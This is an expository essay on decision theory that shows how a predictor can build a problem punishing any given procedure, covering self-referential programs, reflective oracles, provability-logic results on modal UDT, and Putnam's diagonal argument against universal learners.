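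It is awkward for a theory that is supposed to guide action to recommend nothing. Schwarz imagines a Death who predicts correctly only 60% of the time, and whose sister kills anyone who ends up unsure what to do. The agent should presumably just pick one of the two cities, even though further reflection would undermine either choice.

### Hard cases

An agent can lose to a predictor that has never read its code. Suppose again that the predictor reads D, and that D opens the left box. An unrelated program that always opens the left box gets $0, as it would if the predictor had read that program instead. To find out which one the predictor reads, someone has to change the program and check whether the money moves to the other box. If the program now opens the right box, it gets $100 from a predictor that reads D, but still gets $0 from one that reads the program itself.

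Yudkowsky and Soares mention a game of this sort in a footnote. They imagine keeping a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishing anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, whereas the CDT and EDT agents "might win". Those agents aren't certain to win, because either could happen to choose what Fiona chooses.

A long record of success doesn't show that a predictor reads the player either. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour, so it will be right about nearly all of them. But a blue-eyed FDT agent who knows how the predictor works takes both boxes, because the prediction would have been the same whatever her decision function returned.

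Two differently written programs that always agree are a harder case. Suppose D looks up its answers in a long table and another program, E, calculates them, but both give the same answer to every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example of two calculators that may differ in design but agree on every sum. If the predictor reads D, E gets $0. By the test of changing the player, this predictor still doesn't read E, because a rewritten E that opened the other box would get the $100.

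But when an FDT agent running E imagines opening the other box, she imagines D opening it too, because D computes the same function as E. She therefore expects nothing from either box. A CDT agent running E would treat the money as already in place and try to work out what D did. However she reasons, she will open the box that D opened, because E and D always agree. Both theories agree that she gets nothing, but they disagree about what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

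If E only resembles D, the payoff is still clear, because one can run both programs on this problem and see whether their answers match. FDT's advice is less clear. *Cheating Death in Damascus* says that when a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of an agent, the agent should treat the two outputs as varying together, but it concedes that nobody has a full theory of when two algorithms are similar enough. Even perfect agreement can be hard to recognize. Turing's work implies that no general method can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same answers, so an agent who has read D's code may still not know whether she will always agree with it.

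The agent may also be unsure whose choice the predictor has read. Say that she gives probability r to its having read her, and otherwise thinks that it read a stranger, who opens the left box with probability s. If she follows EDT or FDT, and her choice tells her nothing about the stranger's, she values the boxes as follows:

- Left: $100 × (1 − r) × (1 − s)
- Right: $100 × (1 − r) × s

Both lines contain the factor (1 − r), so her doubt affects how much she expects to win but not which box she should open. She should open the one the stranger is less likely to have opened. If r is 0.5 and s is 0.8, the left box is worth $10 to her and the right box $40.

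In Death in Damascus, a little doubt about whom the book describes can reverse the decision. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the entry is about her, and thinks that otherwise it is about a stranger who stays in Damascus with probability 0.9. Staying saves her only if the entry is about the stranger and the stranger has gone to Aleppo, so it is worth 0.01 × 0.1 × $1,000,000, or $1,000. Fleeing saves her only if the entry is about the stranger and the stranger has stayed, and the journey costs $1,000, so it is worth 0.01 × 0.9 × $1,000,000 − $1,000, or $8,000. Under FDT she should flee unless she is more than 99.875% sure that the entry is about her. The threshold is so high because survival is worth a thousand times as much as the journey costs.

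She might wonder whether she is the simulation, since a copy inside the predictor would have the same description of the problem and the same evidence. If the predictor reads the player, this doubt doesn't change what a deterministic agent gets, because the copy and the original share it and choose the same box, and the money is in the other one. If the predictor reads D, a rival who knows D's code and her own can often rule out being the simulation and collect the $100, which an agent running D cannot do.

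## Stating the construction with programs that run other programs

In all these problems, a predictor runs an agent on a problem that contains the predictor itself. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* doubted that a description in English could establish that such a problem exists. The commenter pointed out that Gödel couldn't just assume that arithmetic can refer to itself; he had to construct the self-reference and show exactly what it meant. Another commenter replied that the problem was well specified, and offered a program for the predictor and its boxes to anyone who supplied a program for the agent.

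Such a program is short. Let A be the target procedure, a program that reads a problem description and returns "left" or "right". Let E be the environment, which takes the opened box as input and returns the payoff.

```
E(opened):
    description = the full text of E
    predicted   = A(description)
    if opened == predicted, return $0
    otherwise, return $100
```

To play, A reads E's text and returns a box, and someone runs E on that box. E then runs A on the same text, so A returns the same box again. If that box is the left one, E("left") is $0 and E("right") is $100.

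This works because E's text contains the rule for making the prediction but not the prediction itself. A description that included the prediction might be impossible to write truthfully. Suppose A always opens the box it can infer holds the money. If the author writes that A's copy opened the left box, A infers that the money is on the right and opens the right box, so the sentence is false. Writing "right" fails in the same way. The commenter who defended the problem relied on this difference and pointed out that nobody tells the agent its own output in advance.

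### How E obtains its own text

The first line of E looks suspicious. A programmer can't just paste E's text into E in quotation marks, because the pasted copy would need another copy inside it, and so on. The standard solution is a trick called quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine:

1. Write E with a gap in its first line, and call this unfinished text the template. The first line now reads: "Take the template [gap], fill its gap with the same template in quotation marks, and call the result *description*."
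2. Fill the gap with the template in quotation marks. The finished text is E.
3. Run E. Its first line repeats what the programmer did in step 2, so the result is the text of E.

The quoted template still has its gap, so there is no endless series of copies.

Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a programmer can always do this. By his second recursion theorem, for any program Q with two inputs, there is a program P that, given any input y, does what Q does when given P's own text and y. Here, Q takes any text and any box, runs A on the text, and pays $100 if A's answer is a different box. E is the resulting P. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that the theorem also allows two programs to contain each other's source code.

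### When the construction works

E can punish A only if A returns an answer after reading E's text. It doesn't matter whether A finishes on other inputs. If A runs forever on E's text, E never gets past its second line and never pays anyone, so a rival who has opened a box never gets a result.

No general method can determine in advance whether A will finish, but a programmer can add a time-out. Suppose E runs A for a million steps and sets the prediction to "left" if A hasn't answered by then. E now always finishes, but the same limit must apply to A when it plays. Otherwise, an A that needs two million steps could open the right box and collect $100. Any player who hasn't answered after a million steps should therefore get the left box. An A that never answers then gets nothing, and a rival who opens the right box gets $100.

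In the 2012 discussion, drnickbone found a way for an agent to exploit unequal time limits in the ten-box problem. The agent starts to compute the googolth (10^100th) digit of pi, planning to take box 1 if it is even and box 2 if it is odd. The real agent runs out of time and picks one of the two boxes at random. The simulated agent has unlimited time, so it finishes the calculation and always takes the same box. The money goes into the other one, and the real agent wins half the time instead of at most 10%. drnickbone thought this was cheating. A commenter suggested considering agents that can give a decision whenever they are interrupted. Interrupting such an agent after time t yields a definite procedure, and the predictor should simulate the agent with the same t.

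The two runs of A must also match in everything else that A can detect. Another commenter proposed a program for Problem 1 that takes only box B if it is in a simulation and takes both boxes otherwise. It would check the positions of the stars, or how often cosmic rays flip bits in its memory, to tell whether it is in a simulation. This doesn't work against E, because A's only input is E's text, which is the same in both runs.

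A may study that text in any way that finishes, but it can't run E to find out what each box pays, because computing E("left") means running A, which would run E again, and neither would finish. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) discusses the same regress in a game where each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program that decides by simulating its opponent never finishes if the opponent does the same. The paper avoids this with programs that search for proofs about each other. One of them cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and a bounded version searches every proof up to a fixed length and then stops.

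If A works like this, it always answers, so E can run it. A can easily prove that it will get nothing whichever box it opens, since E runs the same program on the same text. It then applies its rule for ties and gets nothing. A may instead run E for a while and give up. If A stops after a thousand steps and opens the left box, E runs A for slightly longer than that and predicts "left". Logicians can state the whole construction in terms of proofs, without mentioning running times.

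E needs more time than A, because it runs A from start to finish and must also assemble its own text, interpret A's instructions and compare the two boxes. With less time, it would have to guess A's choice. Suppose E stops running A after a thousand steps and predicts "left", while A can run for a million steps. A can then run E on both boxes, find that the right one pays $100, and open it.

A and E can't both have this advantage, because a program that runs another to the end takes more steps than the program it runs. The economist Ken Binmore made a similar point about games in 1987, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote. He wrote that a machine that has its opponents' designs can predict them perfectly, but not while it is also playing.

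A predictor can take shortcuts with some programs, but no predictor can find a shortcut for every program. For example, if A counts to a billion and then always opens the left box, a predictor that analyses the code can skip the counting.

### What a winning rival has to compute

A program that always opens the same box works nothing out, and it wins only if A happens to open the other one.

To win no matter which box A opens, a rival has to find out which box that is. As in the ten-box problem, it can do this by running A, whose code it can copy from E's text. The rival then takes longer than A, unless A's code allows a shortcut, so some people attribute its win to extra thinking time rather than better judgement.

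The rival can be almost identical to the target, like the slightly different versions of TDT in the ten-box problem. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagined two programs, Alice and Bob, that differ only in a source-code comment giving the program's name. Suppose each program opens the left box if the target's code is identical to its own, and otherwise runs the target and opens the box that the target rejects. When E runs Alice, Alice's code matches the target's, so Alice opens the left box and gets nothing. Bob's code contains a different name, so Bob runs Alice and opens the right box for $100.

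In a Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice faces Bob while Bob faces Alice, so if they ignore the names, they have the same problem and reach the same answer. Their problems differ when E runs Alice, because the simulated Alice faces a copy of herself, while Bob faces a program that isn't him. He can open the other box without changing what she does. This difference is a reply to someone's objection that Alice and Bob ought to treat each other as the same program, since otherwise they wouldn't cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

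### A truthful predictor

The predictor in the 2012 problems never lies, and it announces that it has already simulated an agent on this problem. The simulated agent must hear the same announcement, because otherwise it might choose differently. But the announcement seems to be true for the simulated agent only if there was an earlier simulation, which would itself have required an earlier one. A commenter concluded that a truthful predictor must have run infinitely many simulations.

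The same commenter suggested changing the announcement so that it is true for both listeners. The predictor tells each of them that either it simulated the problem before they came in, or they are the simulation and it will present the problem to the real agent afterwards. In another suggestion, the predictor leaves out the history and says only that the boxes contain exactly what they would if it had presented the problem to a TDT agent.

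E's text resembles the second suggestion. It states a rule that fixes the payoffs, and A reads the same rule inside E as it does when it plays. The simulation also doesn't need another simulation inside it. As a commenter explained, the predictor can stop once it has the simulated agent's choice, so that agent's boxes might as well be empty. A therefore runs twice, once inside E and once to play.

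Some commenters argued that a truthful predictor would have to pay the simulated agent too. One calculated that TDT would then collect $2,000,000 in Problem 1, a million in each run, compared with $1,001,000 for CDT. But this changes the problem to one in which the agent values money paid to its simulation. The argument doesn't help TDT in the original problem, where only the real agent is paid.

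### Reflective oracles

Two ordinary programs can't each predict the other by running it, but Fallenstein and colleagues describe an idealized setting in which agents and environments can refer to each other freely. They begin with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have each other's code and predict each other correctly. No pair of choices is consistent with these assumptions. If the first plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails, but then the first would have predicted tails and played it too.

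More computing power doesn't solve this. A machine with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that solves Turing's halting problem, can predict ordinary programs, but it can't always predict another machine with the same oracle. Giving the predictor a stronger oracle doesn't help if the opponent's is stronger still. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) contrasts this infinite hierarchy of oracles with a reflective oracle, a single oracle that answers questions about machines that use it.

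A program can ask a reflective oracle whether some machine M returns 1 with a probability greater than p:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists, at least as a mathematical object. They illustrate it with a machine that queries the oracle about whether the machine itself will return 1 more than half the time, and returns 1 exactly when the oracle answers no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 0.5, the machine would return 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer yes, making x equal to 1. If x were above 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer no, making x equal to 0. The only consistent value is therefore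 0.5. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, note that this holds for every reflective oracle.

The same reasoning applies to the two boxes. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a CDT agent that asks the oracle one question, which amounts to asking which action has the higher expected utility, and acts on the answer. E can run this agent without any regress, because asking one question always finishes. But each time a machine asks, the oracle gives a fresh answer, so the agent may open one box inside E and a different one when it plays. Let x now be the probability that it opens the right box:

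- Opening the left box is worth $100 × x.
- Opening the right box is worth $100 × (1 − x).

If x were above 0.5, the left box would be worth more and the oracle would always send the agent there, making x equal to 0. If x were below 0.5, the oracle would always send it to the right box, making x equal to 1. So x is 0.5, and the agent averages $50. Every rival also averages $50, whichever box it opens.

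The deterministic construction needs a definite choice to punish, so it can't be carried out against this agent. E can find out how likely the agent is to open each box, but it can't run the agent to find out which box it will open when it plays, because that depends on an answer the oracle hasn't given yet. A program that ignores the oracle and always opens the left box still gets nothing from E, while a rival who opens the right box gets $100.

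In the ten-box problem, the predictor beat randomizing agents by detecting exact ties and settling them by a fixed rule. A predictor that relies on a reflective oracle can't do this. It can narrow down the agent's probability as closely as it likes by asking about different values of p. But when p equals that probability, the oracle's answer may be random, so the predictor can never establish the exact value, as Wyeth and colleagues explain. Suppose there are two boxes and the predictor asks the oracle which one the agent is less likely to open. At 50/50 the answer is random, so the money is equally likely to be in either box and no rival can foresee where it is. If the predictor treats anything between 49% and 51% as a tie, the oracle's answer can still be random at the edge of that range.

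When several of these agents play a game, they always reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none could do better by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues also give a stronger definition of the oracle, which lets an agent ask about machines that might never finish.

No real computer can serve as a reflective oracle of this stronger kind. But Wyeth and colleagues show that some of these oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its estimates of the oracle's probabilities so that they converge on the correct values. The program can't compute how close its current estimates are. An agent that must choose by a deadline has to stop the program and use the latest estimates. The agent is then an ordinary program that finishes, so E can run it and make its choice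 the worse one, unless the agent has random bits that E can't predict.

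## Stating the construction in provability logic, and what stronger axioms recover

Soares and Fallenstein describe proof-based UDT, an agent that searches for proofs about its environment instead of simulating it. The environment is a program that computes the agent's payoff, and the agent looks for proofs of what the payoff would be if it chose a given option. It needs no separate method for finding its own copies in the environment, because any proof about the payoff must already account for them.

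In November 2014 Benja Fallenstein used provability logic, which deals with what arithmetic can prove, to turn drnickbone's verbal argument into a theorem about agents of this kind. A day later Fallenstein published a more encouraging theorem, which says that for each problem in a large class, some true axiom makes the agent choose as well as anyone can.

### What the box means

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Gödel encoded sentences and proofs as numbers, so PA can express claims about what PA itself proves. Provability logic, also called GL after Gödel and Martin Löb, studies the structure of such claims. Its characteristic symbol is a box, and □p means that PA proves p. The other symbols are ordinary logic:

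- ¬p means "not p", and p ∧ q means "p and q".
- p → q means "if p, then q", which is also true whenever p is false.
- p ↔ q means that p and q are both true or both false.
- ⊤ is a sentence that is always true, and ⊥ is a contradiction.

So □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures everything PA can prove about its own provability in this language.

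Although everything PA proves is true, Löb showed that PA proves □p → p only when it already proves p. When p is a contradiction, this gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that PA, being consistent, cannot prove ¬□⊥. An agent that reasons in PA therefore can't rule out that PA is inconsistent, and this affects its choices below.

We can evaluate formulas without variables at levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At any level, □p is true if p is true at every lower level. Level 0 has nothing below it, so every boxed formula is true there, even □⊥.

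| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| ¬□□⊥ | false | false | true | true |

PA proves one of these formulas exactly when it is true at every level. The levels are imaginary situations that PA can't rule out. At level 0, PA is inconsistent. At level 1, PA is consistent but proves that it isn't. No level is the real situation, because PA proves nothing false, so □⊥, □□⊥ and all longer versions are false. Boolos (2010) proves in *On GL* that every formula without variables is equivalent to a combination of these sentences. The formula's truth value therefore stops changing at some level, and the value it settles on is its actual one.

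The ladder can also be used to evaluate self-referential sentences. Suppose p is true exactly when PA doesn't prove it, so p ↔ ¬□p. At level 0, □p is true, so p is false. At level 1, □p is false because p fails at level 0, so p is true, and it stays true at every level above. ¬□⊥ has the same truth value at every level, so p is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent. There is exactly one solution because p's truth value at each level depends only on the levels below it. The fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, guarantees a unique solution, up to provable equivalence, whenever p appears only inside boxes. If p appears outside a box, there may be no solution, as with p ↔ ¬p, or more than one, as with p ↔ p.

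The same calculation works for agents. Let p mean that the proof-searching program from Barasz and colleagues cooperates when it plays a copy of itself. The program cooperates exactly when PA proves that the copy does, so p ↔ □p, and p is true at every level from 0 up. The two copies therefore cooperate, although neither contains code for recognizing the other.

### Fallenstein's definitions

Fallenstein represents agents and their surroundings as lists of formulas:

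- An agent with m actions is a list A1, …, Am of formulas without variables. Ai means that the agent takes action i, and GL proves that exactly one formula in the list is true.
- A universe is a similar list U1, …, Un. Uj means that the agent gets the j-th best outcome, so U1 is the best.
- A decision problem is a universe with a slot for an agent, written P(a).
- A decision theory is an agent with a slot for a universe, written T(u), in which u appears only inside boxes.

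Fallenstein's "decision theory" returns a definite action for each problem, so it is a decision procedure, and "modal procedure" is a less confusing name. Only the procedure is restricted to boxes. A universe may run the agent directly, but the agent can act only on what PA proves about the universe, which prevents the endless regress.

When procedure T faces problem P, its action A must satisfy A ↔ T(P(A)). The universe appears in T only inside boxes, so A appears on the right-hand side only inside boxes. The fixed-point theorem then implies that this equation has a single solution up to provable equivalence. Every modal procedure therefore has a definite action on every modal problem, and its outcome is P(A).

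Fallenstein also defines extensionality formally. A problem is extensional if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome, and provably extensional if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

where a ↔ b means that the agents a and b take the same action, and P(a) ↔ P(b) means that they get the same outcome. Every problem in which a appears only outside boxes passes this test, because the outcome then depends only on which action the agent takes.

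If fairness is defined as extensionality, a problem that pays the agent only if PA proves that it takes action 1 is unfair. Consider one agent that always takes action 1, and another that takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise. PA is consistent, so both take action 1. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the second agent takes action 1, and only the first gets paid.

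### Building the evil problem

Fallenstein's name for the problem that a given procedure loses is its "evil" problem. It can be built for any modal procedure T with at least two actions and two outcomes:

1. Write a payoff rule F(a, b) with a slot for the player's action, a, and one for a predicted action, b. The player gets the best outcome if a and b differ, so F1(a, b) is ¬(a ↔ b). The player gets the second-best outcome if they match, so F2(a, b) is a ↔ b. Any other outcomes never occur.
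2. Find B, the action T takes when it is both the player and the agent being predicted, by solving B ↔ T(F(B, B)). The fixed-point theorem supplies the solution.
3. Keep B as the prediction whoever plays. The finished problem is P(a) = F(a, B).

When T plays P, its action satisfies the equation from step 2. That equation has only one solution, so T takes action B, matches the prediction and gets the second-best outcome. An agent that always takes some other action gets the best outcome.

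The problem is provably extensional because B is a fixed formula that does not depend on the player, and a appears only outside boxes. In terms of predictors, P reads T regardless of who is playing.

The fixed-point theorem replaces the quining that the program E needed to obtain its own text, and B replaces the line in which E runs its target. Time limits are irrelevant because B is true or false whether or not anyone has worked out which, though the ladder gives a mechanical method for doing so. Barasz and colleagues had a program that computed what modal agents do against each other, and Fallenstein and Nate Soares later extended the program to a modal version of UDT.

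### The smallest case

Vladimir Slepnev formulated modal UDT, which applies the idea of proof-based UDT in this setting. It works as follows:

```
for each outcome j, from best to worst:
    for each action i, in order:
        if PA proves "if I take action i, I get outcome j":
            take action i and stop
if no search has succeeded, take action 1
```

Followed literally, these instructions need a halting oracle, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist would never end.

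The conditional "If I take action 1, I get the best outcome" is true if the agent doesn't take action 1, regardless of what that action would have led to. This problem is well known, and UDT avoids the worst of it by looking for the best outcome first. If PA could prove that UDT doesn't take action 1, it could also prove the conditional. UDT would then take action 1, and PA would have proved something false.

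Now let UDT face its own evil problem, with two actions and two outcomes. UDT always matches the prediction of itself, and PA can prove this, so PA can prove that UDT never gets the best outcome. "If I take action 1, I get the best outcome" is then equivalent to "I don't take action 1", which means "I take action 2". The searches therefore reduce to these:

1. If PA proves that UDT takes action 2, take action 1.
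2. Otherwise, if PA proves that UDT takes action 1, take action 2.
3. Otherwise, take action 1, since PA easily proves that it leads to the second-best outcome.

UDT takes action 2 only if PA proves that it takes action 1 and doesn't prove that it takes action 2:

A2 ↔ □A1 ∧ ¬□A2

The ladder gives the solution.

| Level | □A1 | □A2 | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | 1 |
| 1 | true | false | 2 |
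| 2 | false | false | 1 |
| 3 and above | false | false | 1 |

At level 0, □A1 and □A2 are both true, so the formula for A2 fails and UDT takes action 1. At level 1, the only lower level is 0, where UDT takes action 1, so □A1 is true, □A2 is false, and UDT takes action 2. From level 2 upwards, the lower levels include both actions, so □A1 and □A2 are both false and UDT takes action 1.

UDT chooses action 1 and gets the second-best outcome, while an agent that always takes action 2 gets the best.

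Level 1 describes an imaginary situation, but because UDT takes action 2 there, PA can't prove that UDT takes action 1. To prove it, PA would have to rule out the possibility that it is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. PA can't do this, even though the possibility is false.

### What a stronger axiom recovers

Barasz and colleagues use a series of systems stronger than PA. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. In symbols, PA+n is PA plus the axiom ¬□…□⊥ with n boxes. All these axioms are true. UDT+n is the version of modal UDT that searches for proofs in PA+n. UDT+0 is the version that has just lost.

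UDT+2 does better on UDT+0's evil problem. Its extra axiom is ¬□□⊥, which means that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency. The axiom is true at level 2 and above, and UDT+0 takes action 1 at all of those levels. PA+2 can therefore prove that UDT+0 takes action 1, and so that anyone who takes action 2 gets the best outcome. UDT+2 would take action 1 only if it had already found a proof that action 1 leads to the best outcome. No such proof exists, because action 1 leads to the second-best outcome and PA+2 proves nothing false. So UDT+2 takes action 2 and gets the best outcome.

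UDT+1 also wins this particular problem, though less directly. PA+1 can't prove that UDT+0 takes action 1, because it can't exclude level 1. But UDT+1 takes action 2 only at level 3 and above, where action 2 wins. The statement "If I take action 2, I get the best outcome" is therefore true at every level, and PA+1 proves it.

The general theorem applies to every provably extensional problem. In such a problem, each action leads to the same outcome for every agent who takes it. Fallenstein adds an axiom that lists the outcome of each action. Suppose that action 3 is the best available and leads to the second-best of all conceivable outcomes. With the new axiom, UDT can prove that it would get this outcome by taking action 3, because GL proves that all agents who take action 3 get the same outcome.

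UDT therefore stops at that proof if it hasn't stopped before. It can't have stopped earlier at a proof that some action leads to a better outcome. It would have taken that action and, since all the axioms are true, got a better outcome than any action leads to, which is impossible. UDT might stop earlier at a different action with the same outcome, but then the two actions tie for best.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version, suggested by Paul Christiano, in which UDT doesn't need an axiom listing the payoff of every action. Such an axiom arguably gives UDT the answer, which makes its optimality less of an achievement. The stronger result compares UDT with any other modal procedure on a provably extensional problem. If UDT's proof system, with only true axioms added, can prove which action the rival takes and what outcome it gets, then UDT does at least as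 well. As before, UDT can prove that taking the rival's action would bring the same outcome, so it takes that action unless it first finds something at least as good.

A comment on the same post answers the complaint more fully, crediting Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff with the observation that UDT needs no axiom about the particular problem, only a strong enough consistency axiom, such as that of PA+n for large enough n. By Boolos's theorem, the payoff of each action is determined by which of □⊥, □□⊥ and longer versions, up to some finite length, are true. If an axiom implies that the longest of these is false, it also implies that the shorter ones are false, which settles all the payoffs. So for every provably extensional problem, UDT+n chooses optimally for all sufficiently large n.

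### Every version has an evil problem

UDT+2 is a modal procedure too. Logicians can express provability in PA+2 using the ordinary box, because PA+2 proves p exactly when PA proves ¬□□⊥ → p. Fallenstein's recipe therefore applies to UDT+2 without any change. The ladder gives the actions in the smallest case:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
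| UDT+0 on its own evil problem | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| UDT+2 on UDT+0's evil problem | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| UDT+2 on its own evil problem | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

On its own evil problem, UDT+2 chooses action 1, as UDT+0 did. The new problem punishes that choice, and the agent that always takes action 2 wins again. UDT+2 acts differently only at level 3, whereas UDT+0 did so only at level 1. PA+2 can't rule out level 3, so it can't prove what UDT+2 does.

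PA+4 can prove it, and UDT+4 wins this problem. But UDT+4 has an evil problem of its own, in which the exceptional level is 5, and the pattern continues for every n. Each provably extensional problem has a strong enough version of UDT, but no single version is strong enough for all of them.

An ordinary program can escape this series. Since the truth of formulas without variables is computable, a program can take any provably extensional modal problem, calculate the outcome of each action and choose the best. It wins every such problem, including the evil problem of every UDT+n. Because the program evaluates the universe directly instead of acting on what PA proves about it, it isn't a modal procedure. Fallenstein's construction therefore doesn't apply to it, and the problem built to make it lose can't be written as a modal problem. But E can run any program, so it can still punish this one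 if it outputs an answer when given E's text.

### Problems the theorem doesn't cover

The optimality results need extensionality, and they fail when the universe depends on what PA proves about the agent. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent takes one box. A program that always takes one box gets the million, because PA easily proves that it will. Fallenstein and Soares ran this case on their program and found that modal UDT takes its default action, whichever that is. This result led them to find a mistake in their earlier proof of a different answer. UDT gets $1,000 if its default is to take both boxes. If its default is to take one box, it gets nothing, because PA can't prove that it takes one.

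No single procedure can win every problem of this kind. For example, one problem might pay if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and another if PA proves that the agent takes action 2. An agent that always takes action 1 wins the first, and an agent that always takes action 2 wins the second. But every box is true at level 0, so a modal procedure takes the same action there whatever problem it faces. If that action is 1, PA can't prove that the procedure takes action 2 in any problem, so the procedure misses the second payment. If that action is 2, it misses the first payment for the same reason.

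A stronger predictor makes this pair of problems easier. If the universes use PA+100, they ignore the lowest levels, and a commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* points out that a single agent can then win both by taking one action if its proof search succeeds and the other if it fails. The commenter thinks that with N actions, and one such problem for each, a single procedure can win them all exactly when the universes use PA+(N−1) or stronger.

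Barasz and colleagues met similar obstacles when they looked for an optimal modal agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For any two modal agents that don't always act alike, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. One of their examples, TrollBot, cooperates with an agent only if PA proves that the agent would cooperate with a program that always defects, so it rewards its opponent for behaviour in a different game. They also describe a family of slow opponents, each of which needs a stronger consistency assumption than the one before. Any modal agent that defects against the program that always defects will fail to reach mutual cooperation with any sufficiently slow member of this family.

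In the basic version of UDT, a later search can't rely on the consistency of the system that the earlier searches used, so it may be unable to prove that they failed. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* therefore defines an escalating version that strengthens its axioms with each search, using PA+1 for the first, PA+2 for the second and so on. Patrick LaVictoire had made two conjectures about this agent, both of which are false. The first was that in simple problems, a predictor using a stronger system than any of the agent's searches would always predict the agent correctly. The second was that the agent would choose the best action given a correct prediction.

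The counterexample to his claim about the agent's choice has two actions, α and β. Action β yields 5. Action α yields 10, unless PA+100 proves that the agent takes β, in which case α yields nothing. The agent begins by looking for a proof in PA+1 that α yields 10. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the agent takes β, and α would yield nothing. PA+1 can't prove that PA+100, a stronger system, is consistent, so the search fails. The agent's next two searches fail as well. It then proves that β yields 5, takes β and gets 5, whereas an agent that always takes α gets 10.

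PA+100 predicts the escalating agent correctly in that problem, but fails after a small change. If α instead pays 10 when PA+100 proves that the agent takes β, and nothing otherwise, the agent again takes β. PA+100 can't prove this because it doesn't exclude levels 100 and 101 of the ladder, where the agent still takes α. The post suggests giving the predictor a far stronger system, which adds to PA every true statement that all whole numbers have some mechanically checkable property. No program can list all of those statements.

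## The same construction against forecasters and learning algorithms

The diagonal construction is decades older than the debate about TDT. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used it against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which was meant to define how strongly a body of evidence supports a prediction. Putnam treated such a system as the design for a learning machine that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for the next digit. Sterkenburg (2017), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains the argument in terms of two conditions:

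- If the digits follow any pattern that a program could generate, the machine must eventually start giving the correct next digit a probability above 0.5, and never stop.
- A program must be able to calculate the machine's probabilities.

No machine meets both. A program can run any candidate machine before it has seen a digit, then write down 0 if the machine gives 1 a probability above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The program then shows the machine that digit, runs it again, and chooses the second digit in the same way. It can continue like this forever, so the sequence is computable, yet the machine never gives the correct digit a probability above 0.5.

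Carnap answered that an inductive logic needs to detect only laws of finite span, in which each digit depends on a fixed number of digits just before it. He said that no physicist would seriously consider Putnam's example, a law that the prime-numbered positions are red. Putnam thought that scientists could discover such a law if it were true, so an adequate reconstruction of their methods had to be able to discover it too.

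Putnam also thought scientists already had a method that met both conditions. They list hypotheses as people propose them, and predict with the first one on the list that fits all the data so far. This method finds any true computable hypothesis, provided somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg objects that this describes a general scheme and not a specific method. Once a program supplies the proposals, the scheme becomes a computable predictor, and the diagonal argument applies to it.

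Another response is to give up the second condition. Ray Solomonoff proposed averaging the predictions of all computable probability rules, giving each rule a positive weight. Suppose a forecaster that gives the correct digit probability p receives a penalty of −log₂ p bits. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows that if a rule has weight 1/8, the average's total penalty never exceeds that rule's by more than 3 bits, however long the sequence. But no program can compute the average. No program can compute Solomonoff's better-known proposal either, though its predictions are at least limit-computable, like some reflective oracles. A program that stops the approximation to meet a deadline is an ordinary predictor and has its own losing sequence.

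### Forecasting the rain

Statisticians met the same problem in weather forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other forecast probability. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent Bayesian forecaster expects to be well calibrated. Dawid doubted that any prior would be calibrated for every possible sequence of weather, but did not rule it out.

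Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no prior can be calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes. Imagine that Nature reads each forecast before setting the chance of rain. If the forecast is 50% or lower, Nature adds 50 percentage points to it. If the forecast is higher than 50%, Nature sets the chance at 100% minus the forecast. It therefore rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%. The chance never equals the forecast, so no prior is calibrated against this weather.

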